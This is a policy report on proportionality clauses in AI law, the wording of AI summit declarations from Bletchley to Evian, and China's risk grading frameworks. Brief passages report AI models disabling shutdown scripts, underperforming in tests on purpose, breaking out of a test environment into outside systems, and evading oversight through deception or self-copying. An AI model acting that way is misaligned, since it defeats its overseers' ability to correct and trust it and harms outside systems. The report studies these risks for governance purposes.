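The European Commission declined to ban emotion recognition in migration, reasoning that nobody had shown lighter rules to be insufficient. This is an argument from proportionality, a principle that appears in most texts on AI risk. A proportionality clause ties the weight of a duty to the size of the risk or to the burden on the party it binds. Few people would object to that in general, but "proportionality" has two meanings, and a developer who wants fewer duties can appeal to either.

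### Two meanings of proportionality

In EU constitutional law, proportionality limits what public authorities may do. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues describe a three-part test in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). A measure must be suitable, meaning it serves a legitimate aim with at least some effect. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. An order taking a model off the market for three months because of one faulty feature would fail the necessity test if switching off the feature would protect people just as well. Courts give regulators some discretion when the assessment is technically complex.

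Proportionality can also mean that duties should grow with risk. A recruitment tool has more duties under the AI Act than a spam filter because it can do more harm. This principle can justify heavier duties as well as lighter ones, whereas a company usually invokes the constitutional test to make a rule lighter.

De Gregorio and Dunn (2022), in *The European risk-based approaches*, connect the two meanings by arguing that the EU uses risk as a proxy for a constitutional balance between fundamental rights and economic freedom. On their reading, EU digital laws seek "optimal" rather than "maximum" precautions, to avoid constraining companies excessively. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, goes further and concludes that the risk levels were mainly meant to avoid burdening harmless software, and only secondarily to manage risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined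 AI so broadly that uniform rules would have burdened a great deal of such software. Mahler's account explains the minimal-risk tier well, but not the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later because the tiers covered too little.

### Five clauses compared

The most recent of these clauses is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed on 9 November. The table compares it with four older texts.

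| Text | What the clause adjusts | Who applies it first | Whom it helps most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recitals 26 and 176 | The rules, to "the intensity and scope of the risks"; the Act may not go beyond what is necessary | EU lawmakers | Companies with low-risk systems |
| Hiroshima Code, preamble | All eleven actions, "in line with a risk-based approach" | The developer | The developer |
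| Council of Europe convention, Article 1 | National measures, "graduated and differentiated" by severity and probability | The state | Governments that want latitude |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Scrutiny, documentation and reporting, to the systemic risk | The developer, then the AI Office | Developers of less risky models, and small companies |
| Paris Declaration | Developers' support for independent evaluation | The developer | The developer |

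All five clauses benefit people whom AI might harm if the assessor rates the risk as high, but those people rarely take part in the assessment. The Council of Europe's wording is probably the most useful to them, because it refers to severity and probability and binds a public authority. Critics could cite it against a state that adopted only a voluntary guide for AI in policing.

The Paris wording is the weakest. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and even then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that it has no existing arrangement to extend. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories commit to independent third-party evaluation without these qualifications, but a developer would naturally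 cite the paragraph written for developers.

A draft of the EU's Code of Practice had a more demanding version of the clause. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed the three parts of the constitutional test and then called for stricter measures for "higher risk tiers or uncertain risks of severe harm". The proportionality recital in the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties scrutiny to the size of the systemic risk and does not mention uncertainty, which is now covered by a separate recital on the precautionary principle.

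### The argument for a permissive bias

The case that such clauses favour permission has four steps:

1. **The costs of a rule are immediate and easy to document.** Mougan and colleagues count the computing, time and staff that an evaluation needs, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. A company can put most of these in a budget. No single metric captures how much an evaluation reveals about a danger.
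2. **Catastrophic harm is uncertain and disputed.** *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They advise policymakers not to act on such speculation.
3. **The company usually makes the first assessment.** De Gregorio and Dunn describe how the EU's data protection law leaves companies to balance their own interests against other people's rights. They cite the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert, who warned that this could favour corporations over citizens.
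4. **The restriction bears the burden of justification.** An authority that delays a release must show that the delay is necessary, while one that does nothing seldom has to defend itself. The developer can almost always suggest something milder, such as another filter, and the authority then has to explain why it would not work as well.

De Gregorio and Dunn consider the AI Act an exception to the third step, because lawmakers set its risk tiers themselves. But they wrote about the 2021 proposal, and the later rules for general-purpose models leave developers much more discretion. The second step is also weaker if nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because a developer then has no basis for calling the risk too small to justify a duty. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument favours permission only if permission is already the default.

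Kaminski writes that risk regulation, as many scholars understand it, tries to avoid laws that are too strict, while precaution tries to avoid laws that are too lax. Proportionality clauses could guard against both errors, but most complaints will be about strictness, because a company knows what a needless test cost it, while people endangered by a lax rule may not find out until the harm occurs.

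### One clause, two duties

Suppose two companies that signed the Paris Declaration have equally capable models. Each has tested its model 60 times on a closed network, and neither model has escaped. An outside evaluation would cost €2 million, and both companies estimate that an escape would cause €100 million in damage. They have to decide whether the evaluation is "proportionate to the risk".

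Company A relies on the observed frequency of escapes, which is 0 in 60. It therefore puts the expected harm at zero, finds that a €2 million evaluation would be disproportionate, and concludes that it has no duty.

Company B points out that a model that escapes only occasionally could also pass 60 tests. It uses a cautious upper limit, the escape rate *p* at which 60 clean tests in a row would still have a 5 percent chance of happening:

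(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

If the model has just one comparable opportunity after release, the expected harm at this rate is 0.049 × €100 million, or about €4.9 million. This is more than twice the cost of an evaluation, so Company B concludes that it must support one.

Gasiola and colleagues describe both ways of handling uncertainty and consider neither correct in every case. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would oblige Company A to publish the 4.9 percent alongside its estimate of zero. With only ten clean tests, Company A's estimate would still be zero, but Company B's upper limit would rise to 26 percent. Under Company B's method, a developer with less evidence has to accept more outside scrutiny.

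The Paris Declaration is voluntary, so no authority can settle the disagreement under it. Under the EU Code, the AI Office could ask Company A to justify its figure. An estimate of exactly zero would also be hard to reconcile with the safety margin the Code requires.

### When proportionality requires more

Defenders of these clauses reply that duties tied to risk must grow when the risk grows. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, show how a regulator could apply this to tests of hacking ability. The regulator would begin with HonestCyberEval, which is cheap because it points the model to code containing planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so testing could stop there. A model that passes would move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, and then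 perhaps to CyberGym, which has many more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. The regulator would continue until it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

The constitutional test can also count against a token requirement. Mougan and colleagues argue that an evaluation is suitable only if it is informative enough, so one that every new model passes may not qualify. But a regulator could respond by dropping that evaluation instead of replacing it with a harder one. Mougan and colleagues also weigh a developer's burden partly by how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". On that view, a company that announced a launch date before testing its model would have a weak case for skipping a slow evaluation.

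Another reply is that proportionality protects small developers. A start-up with 30 employees cannot produce the same paperwork as Google, and identical duties could leave the market to the largest companies. The EU Code therefore lets smaller signatories submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access. This is reasonable for paperwork, but a developer's small size does not make its model less dangerous. Article 17 of the AI Act handles this fairly well for high-risk systems by allowing smaller organisations simpler quality management, provided it is still rigorous enough to make the system comply.

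### Pairing proportionality with precaution

The precautionary principle addresses uncertainty directly. Kaminski traces it to German environmental law and notes that the EU put it into its treaties in 1992 without defining it. Its weaker form allows regulators to act before anyone has proved cause and effect. Its stronger form requires them to regulate until it is clear there is no danger of serious harm.

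Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaiian bill that adopts the stronger form, which "shifts the burden of proof" to innovators by requiring them to show that their technology does no harm. The magazine calls this a way to kill off any new technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more fundamentally that the strong form rules out every option, because precautions are risky too. For example, banning a biology model might prevent an attack but might also delay a vaccine.

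EU law mostly uses the weaker form of the precautionary principle and combines it with proportionality. In guidance from 2000, the Commission wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and that regulators should examine the costs of inaction as well as those of action. This partly answers the argument that proportionality favours permission, because regulators then weigh the harm a rule might prevent as well as the cost of compliance.

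Two judgments from 2002 show that a court may uphold or annul a restriction. In a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, the drug company Alpharma challenged an EU ban on using one of its antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. The court upheld the ban even though scientists had not established how far antibiotic resistance would spread to people. In the other case, from which Kaminski quotes, the same court described precaution as putting health, safety and the environment before economic interests, but it annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because there was no new scientific evidence against them.

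It is less certain how much this tradition still influences digital law. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that European risk regulation in this field is moving away from the precautionary principle and relies more on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. The EU Code is a partial exception because it includes a recital on precaution.

### Has a clause ever increased a duty?

The best example of proportionality requiring stricter regulation comes from climate law. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the country's climate act partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The court reasoned that proportionality forbids one generation from using up most of the remaining carbon budget and leaving the next with drastic limits on its freedom. Parliament adopted a stricter 2030 target that June. The judges could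 rely on an estimated carbon budget, but AI has no equivalent measure of how much more risk can be taken.

There appears to be no comparable decision on AI yet. The series of hacking tests that Mougan and colleagues describe is hypothetical. Authorities have had few chances to use the clauses this way, because the texts in the table are voluntary, not yet fully applicable or only recently enforceable.

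Drafters can choose the default themselves without waiting for a court. Signatories of the EU Code recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. The Code's exception to outside evaluation also puts the burden on the developer. Under it, Company A would have to show that its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, and 60 clean tests would not be enough. The Paris signatories could likewise have promised independent evaluation unless the developer shows that the risk is too small to justify it.

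## Why do AI declarations pair risk with innovation?

Governments paired proportionate regulation with economic growth in their first joint declaration on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises AI's benefits and takes account of its risks. Later declarations still mentioned the benefits, but by February 2026 they no longer used the word "risk".

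### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed on a declaration. It begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", turns to the dangers in the third paragraph, and soon warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control as particular concerns, and promised research and "risk-based policies" in response.

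The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government declarations. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It has the most detailed wording on severe risk of any of these texts, covering models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit. China signed neither text, although it had signed at Bletchley and, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes,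 signed again in Paris.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists making AI accessible as its first priority. The only risks its signatories promised to address were those to "information integrity", and the statement does not mention thresholds. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories.

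The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, for different and partly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

The G7 moved closer to Vance's position that June, when its leaders called for more innovation and adoption in a statement on "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025). Only eight of the statement's nearly 50 commitments recognised any risk, according to the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits.

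India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". In the closest passage, the signatories considered it important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". The United States and Britain endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. An Indian embassy's copy lists 87 countries and two organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91.

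The table shows how often four words appear in each text, including its headings but not its title or list of signatories. The count for "risk" includes "risk-based", and the count for "access" includes words such as "accessible". The Evian row, for the G7 summit of June 2026, covers only the sentences on AI in a longer economic statement.

| Text | Signatories | Most severe wording on risk | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Innovation" | "Access" |
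|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 12 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | "the broad range of risks from AI" | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | "severe risks", including self-copying models | 20 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union | "risks of AI to information integrity" | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
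| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, EU, a UN fund | "potential security aspects" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Evian, June 2026 | G7, with three partner countries in support | "potential risks" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Governments paired risk with innovation from the start. They mentioned innovation twice at Bletchley and four times in New Delhi, where they no longer mentioned the danger and wrote much more about access. Word counts are a crude measure, though, because the texts differ in length, and the Seoul ministers' statement is the longest. Also, two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text come from a sentence commending the earlier summits.

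### Safety returns at Evian

Two events had made AI's dangers harder to leave out of a declaration by the time the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes both as shocks to the leaders. The first was Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find security holes had exposed weaknesses in government systems, and the second was an American restriction on foreign access to advanced models. According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), the Trump administration cited an unspecified national security concern and barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, so Anthropic had to suspend them for every customer.

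Little of this appears in the leaders' written texts. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's "emerging opportunities and potential risks", in that order, and cyber experts to share information. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) also quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models.

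The leaders discussed safety more openly in person. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies, on the theme of "safe, rapid and effective deployment". Afterwards, French President Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* that "We all want innovation", but that governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity. He listed nine unanimous statements from the summit, none devoted to AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the two companies' chief executives proposed an American-led alliance to shape international rules. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

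The American order was a rare case of a government withholding a frontier model, and America's allies treated it mainly as a supply problem. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Safety had thus returned partly as a question of who should have the models, rather than whether anyone should have them. Loss of control came up more directly when the G7's digital ministers met in October, and "safety" was back in the title of the Paris Declaration in November.

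### The price of a signature

A declaration needs the consent of every government that signs it. If one government objects to the word "catastrophic", the others can either delete it or lose that government's signature. Hardly any government objects to "opportunities". The host also wants many signatories as proof of success, but the more countries it invites, the more likely one is to object to any particular warning.

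The history fits this explanation only in part. The declaration with the most signatories is the only one that mentions no risks, and the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration also contains the word "voluntary" ten times, so governments gave up very little by endorsing it. But China, India and the United States all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm. And in Seoul, 27 ministers agreed on stronger language than ten leaders had the day before.

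The host's priorities probably mattered at least as much as the number of signatories. Britain wanted a summit on frontier risk, while India "widened the lens" to development, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The American government had also changed between Seoul and Paris. No public drafting records show which of these factors led negotiators to remove a given phrase.

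### Trust as a route to adoption

The pairing also rests on an argument that safety and growth support each other. People avoid products they do not trust, so if independent tests show that an AI system is reliable, more hospitals and banks will buy it and its benefits will spread. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Recommendations for the G7 2025 Summit* argues for testing, audits and certification as a way of "giving people the confidence to use AI".

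The idea that AI's benefits depend on trust has lasted longer than the warnings. At Bletchley, governments wanted public trust to "fully realise" AI's potential. In Paris, they wrote that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", and in New Delhi, they called trustworthy AI the foundation for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". An official who wants money for a testing institute can make this argument to a finance minister who isn't interested in catastrophic risks.

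Trust is different from safety, however. A company can gain trust through advertising, and customers may not trust a product that is safe. Frontier AI also poses dangers that ordinary customers never see. A hospital may be satisfied with a model that could help somebody else build a weapon, so customers' confidence gives the developer little reason to address that danger.

### Risk tiers as a way to build a market

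Governments also compete for the AI industry, and some scholars think this competition shaped the EU's approach to risk from the beginning. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, the political scientist Regine Paul (2024) asks why the European Commission was so attracted to risk as an organising idea. From policy documents and interviews with experts, she concludes that the Commission used risk analysis to help create a common European market for AI. She finds neither of two standard explanations sufficient: that sorting by risk is a rational way to solve problems, and that it makes a regulator look legitimate.

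She describes two steps. In the first, semiosis, the Commission gave meaning to AI, which was a vague and unsettled field, by dividing it into acceptable and dangerous uses. In the second, structuration, it built that division into rules. It proposed to outlaw some uses that raised deep conflicts of values and, at least in its rhetoric, to control high-risk systems tightly. It could then market what remained as a European brand, "cutting-edge AI … trusted throughout the world". The University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act* adds that the intended competitors were the United States and China.

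On this reading, risk tiers identify markets as well as dangers, and a ban can help to sell whatever it does not cover. For example, an investor who knows that social scoring is illegal and spam filters are almost unregulated can invest in spam filters with more confidence.

Other work broadly supports this account. Bareis (2024) interprets the AI Act partly as a reaction to the power of non-European platforms, and *The European Union's AI Act* lists a single market and a first-mover advantage among the EU's aims, along with protecting its core values. France had similar hopes for the Paris summit. An Élysée background note (2025) described a coalition of European companies that would prepare the ground for future "international artificial intelligence champions".

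Paul studied the Commission, so applying her explanation to the summits is an inference. It fits Paris and New Delhi fairly well and Bletchley less well. Some of the market language also has a legal cause. The EU bases much of its product legislation on its power to harmonise the single market, so it has to justify new rules in those terms. An economic motive also doesn't make a rule weak, since companies still have to obey the bans in Article 5, whatever the Commission hoped to gain from them.

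### What the pairing does to restraint

Suppose a government values safety measures only to the extent that they increase adoption. It would support independent testing that delays a medical AI model by three weeks but persuades 200 hospitals to buy it. But it would see no value in withholding the model, however dangerous, because no hospital would then buy it and preventing a disaster would not count as a benefit.

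Temporary restraint can still pass the test. After two crashes, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, partly because passengers would not have trusted it otherwise. A government could delay an AI model for the same reason, since one disaster might turn the public against the whole technology. But this argument works only if the model will eventually go on sale, so it cannot justify abandoning a model permanently or banning superintelligence for what might be decades.

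The Bletchley text leaves more room for restraint than the New Delhi text, because preventing catastrophic harm is a reason to act whether or not it helps anyone sell AI. The governments at Bletchley agreed only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but a campaigner for a pause could still cite their warning in support of one. The New Delhi text contains no comparable warning.

### The case for access

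Many developing countries see access to AI as a matter of justice, and would reject the suggestion that the change from safety to access was a retreat. A few rich countries have most of the chips, models and expertise, and the rest of the world risks paying for AI without sharing in the gains. The New Delhi signatories wrote that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and stressed affordable access to the resources needed to develop and use it. The ministers in Seoul had also wanted countries to share the benefits equitably.

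Safety standards from rich countries can make inequality worse. Suppose an AI tool that reads chest X-rays misses 10 of every 100 cases of tuberculosis. It would do worse than radiologists in a city hospital who miss five. But in a rural district with no radiologist, where 60 cases go unnoticed, it would find 50 more. A single rule that required the tool to match the city hospital's radiologists would keep it out of the district, where more people would die of undetected tuberculosis.

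This is a strong argument against careless limits on ordinary AI, but a weaker one against limits on training the next frontier model, because pausing that training would leave the X-ray tool in use. Poorer countries would still lose something, since frontier abilities often become available later in cheap software. But a pandemic or a cyberattack would reach them too, and most have no say in the decisions of the companies that might cause one. Concern for justice therefore supports giving these countries a say in how much risk developers take, as well as access to the developers' products.

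### Weighing the benefits

Another reply is that policymakers have to count the benefits of AI too, because delaying it also harms people. Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the AI Act for having no risk-benefit analysis. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, reports that he wants regulators to assess the potential benefits of an AI use to society as well as its dangers. Medicines regulators already do this when they approve a cancer drug with severe side effects.

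Weighing benefits can also favour delaying release. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicines but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected loss from a pandemic is 20,000 lives. A six-month delay would mean 5,000 deaths that the medicines would have prevented. If the extra work on safeguards halved the chance of a pandemic, it would save an expected 10,000 lives, so the developer should delay. If the original chance were one in ten thousand, the same work would save only 1,000, and the developer should release the model without delay.

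Nobody can estimate such a probability with confidence, but the comparison could at least show that the model has to be delayed. Governments did not commit to making this comparison in any of the summit texts, and they never agreed on what should happen when the risks outweigh the benefits.

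## How does China's classification and grading compare?

China endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but its domestic AI rules grew out of an older administrative method called classification and grading (*fenlei fenji*). Officials or companies first sort things by type, then rank those within each type by importance or by the harm that would follow if something went wrong. A hospital, for example, might first separate its medical records from its payroll files, then, among the medical records, rank a genetic database of a million people far above one clinic's appointment list.

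### From networks to chatbots

The Chinese government has required graded protection of computer systems since 1994. Under the current multi-level protection scheme, network operators determine their network's level based on who would be harmed, and how badly, if the network failed or an intruder took it over.

| Who or what would suffer | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
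| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Operators register networks at level 2 or above with the police, and those at level 3 or above need regular outside testing. Harm to individuals never raises a network above level 2, while any harm to national security puts it at level 3 or higher. The EU built its high-risk tier largely around people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the two traditions started from different ideas of what makes a system important.

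The Data Security Law of 2021 extended the method to data. Authorities rank data by its value to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. "Core data" on matters such as national security gets the strictest protection. "Important data", which ministries and regions list in catalogues, comes next.

China extended grading to AI in March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. Regulators grade providers by their number of users, the kind of content, the importance of the data and how much the algorithm influences behaviour. They also consider whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that people could use it to spread views or organise others. A short-video app qualifies, but warehouse scheduling software does not. Providers of qualifying services must carry out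 a security assessment and, within ten working days of launch, file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, use the same trigger. They call for classified and graded supervision but leave the grades to later rules. They formally require only a security assessment and a filing, but the CAC reviews a chatbot before its public launch, so the filing works much like a licence. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The measures do not cover AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

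### Three versions of a safety framework

In October 2023 China also made grading part of its diplomacy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, the government called for a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels (quoted in Guo and Feng, *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, 2026). To implement the initiative, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published a voluntary framework in September 2024 (English text reproduced in SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold, and warned that AI might one day copy itself and try to take control from humans.

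The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework proposed grading risks but did not define the grades. TC260 added them in version 2.0, in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The grade depends on what the AI is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Suppose a museum uses a model to label old photographs, and a power company uses the same model to balance electricity supply across a province. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but the power company's use would rank higher on purpose and scale.

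TC260 put use and capability on one scale by including intelligence, whereas the EU handles them in separate chapters of its law. A single scale could help in grading the autonomous coding agent, which usually falls into the EU's minimal-risk tier whatever its abilities. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it, and until they do, no legal duty depends on the grade.

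Version 2.0 also covers catastrophic risk in more detail. TC260 warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on them out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it said humans should make the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology cited by Sheehan and Singer, considers the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes.

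TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later on 14 September, cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example matches what OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face that summer. The framework also notes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that humans may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It calls for research towards agreed principles on catastrophic risk and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but it still names innovation and development as the first priority.

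Chinese terminology for these dangers is still unsettled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. Regulators will find it hard to grade this risk without an agreed definition.

### The standards of 2026

None of the three frameworks is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising companies. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's but expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0 was released, and rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect within a year of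 that release.

China Briefing reports that on 15 July 2026 TC260 released a draft of the formal standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after the release.

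The committee's AI working group met three days after the draft came out. According to a Sina repost, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), the group discussed a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents and voted on sector guides for broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. Companies that must follow such texts often help write them. Alibaba, Huawei and two of the largest state banks helped draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to the security of AI applications that the committee issued for comment in January.

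China has no general AI law to unify these measures. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), an official commentary from July, lists an amended Cybersecurity Law that now mentions AI, along with separate rules for synthetic media and generative AI. The scholars' draft in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) would have gone further by requiring a permit for products and services on a "negative list". *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle*, a Chinese law article, says China still lacks detailed law on AI grading and recommends learning from the EU's tiers.

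### Yellow lines and red lines

The Chinese text closest to the Seoul commitments is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a template for developers that came from outside the regulator. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published it in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's three zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine precautions. If a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

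One red line concerns models "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Evaluators test for this with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biological research. These tests are easy to repeat, but a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being able to guide a beginner through making one.

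The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to the leading models of mid-2025. It covers seven areas of risk and reports that no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Models have since become far better at hacking and research, so these results are weak evidence about today's models. The framework is voluntary, and crossing a red line "can" trigger restrictions but does not require them.

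Concordia AI published another framework in November 2026, this time with the developer Z.AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. This is an important gap to fill in China, where many leading developers release their weights and could not recall a dangerous model.

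### Borrowed words and common roots

The yellow line has a documented Western source. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper that set out the approach behind the Shanghai laboratory's safety work, presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's scaling policy. The management cycle also came from abroad. In *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, recommended identifying, assessing and responding to risks, and wrote that it had drawn widely on international experience. China's general standard on risk management is a translation of ISO 31000, the guide from which NIST took its definition.

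Researchers also borrow tools. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds existing schemes for grading language models fragmented and proposes three levels based on an improved version of DREAD. Microsoft developed DREAD to rank software flaws by factors such as the damage they could do and how many users they would affect.

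The five grades in TC260's framework more likely come from a domestic source. The same committee oversaw the current standard for grading networks, which also has five levels, whereas the EU has four tiers. But the network scheme also drew on foreign work. A 1999 Chinese standard set out five levels of computer security that closely follow classes in the Orange Book, a US Defense Department manual from the 1980s. Some of the resemblance between Chinese and Western grading therefore goes back to military computing.

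Other shared phrases are weak evidence of borrowing. Xinhua quotes the chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai as supporting "risk-oriented" governance, and the EU calls its approach "risk-based", but no published record connects the two. Chinese officials were already using "red line" in the 2000s for limits on the loss of farmland, so the phrase need not have come from the campaigners who also use it.

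### The EU pyramid and the Chinese system

The table separates the Chinese rules that bind companies from the framework that does not, because the framework contains much of the strictest-sounding language.

| | EU AI Act | China's binding rules | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules sort | AI systems by intended use, and models separately by capability | Networks, data and online services | AI risks, by use, intelligence and scale |
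| Who does the sorting | Lawmakers list the uses, and providers apply the list | Regulators set the criteria, providers file and the CAC reviews | Sector regulators, if they adopt it |
| Which harms count | Health, safety, fundamental rights, and large-scale harm from the most capable models | National security, social order, public opinion and mobilisation, and people's rights | The same, plus jobs, weapons and loss of control |
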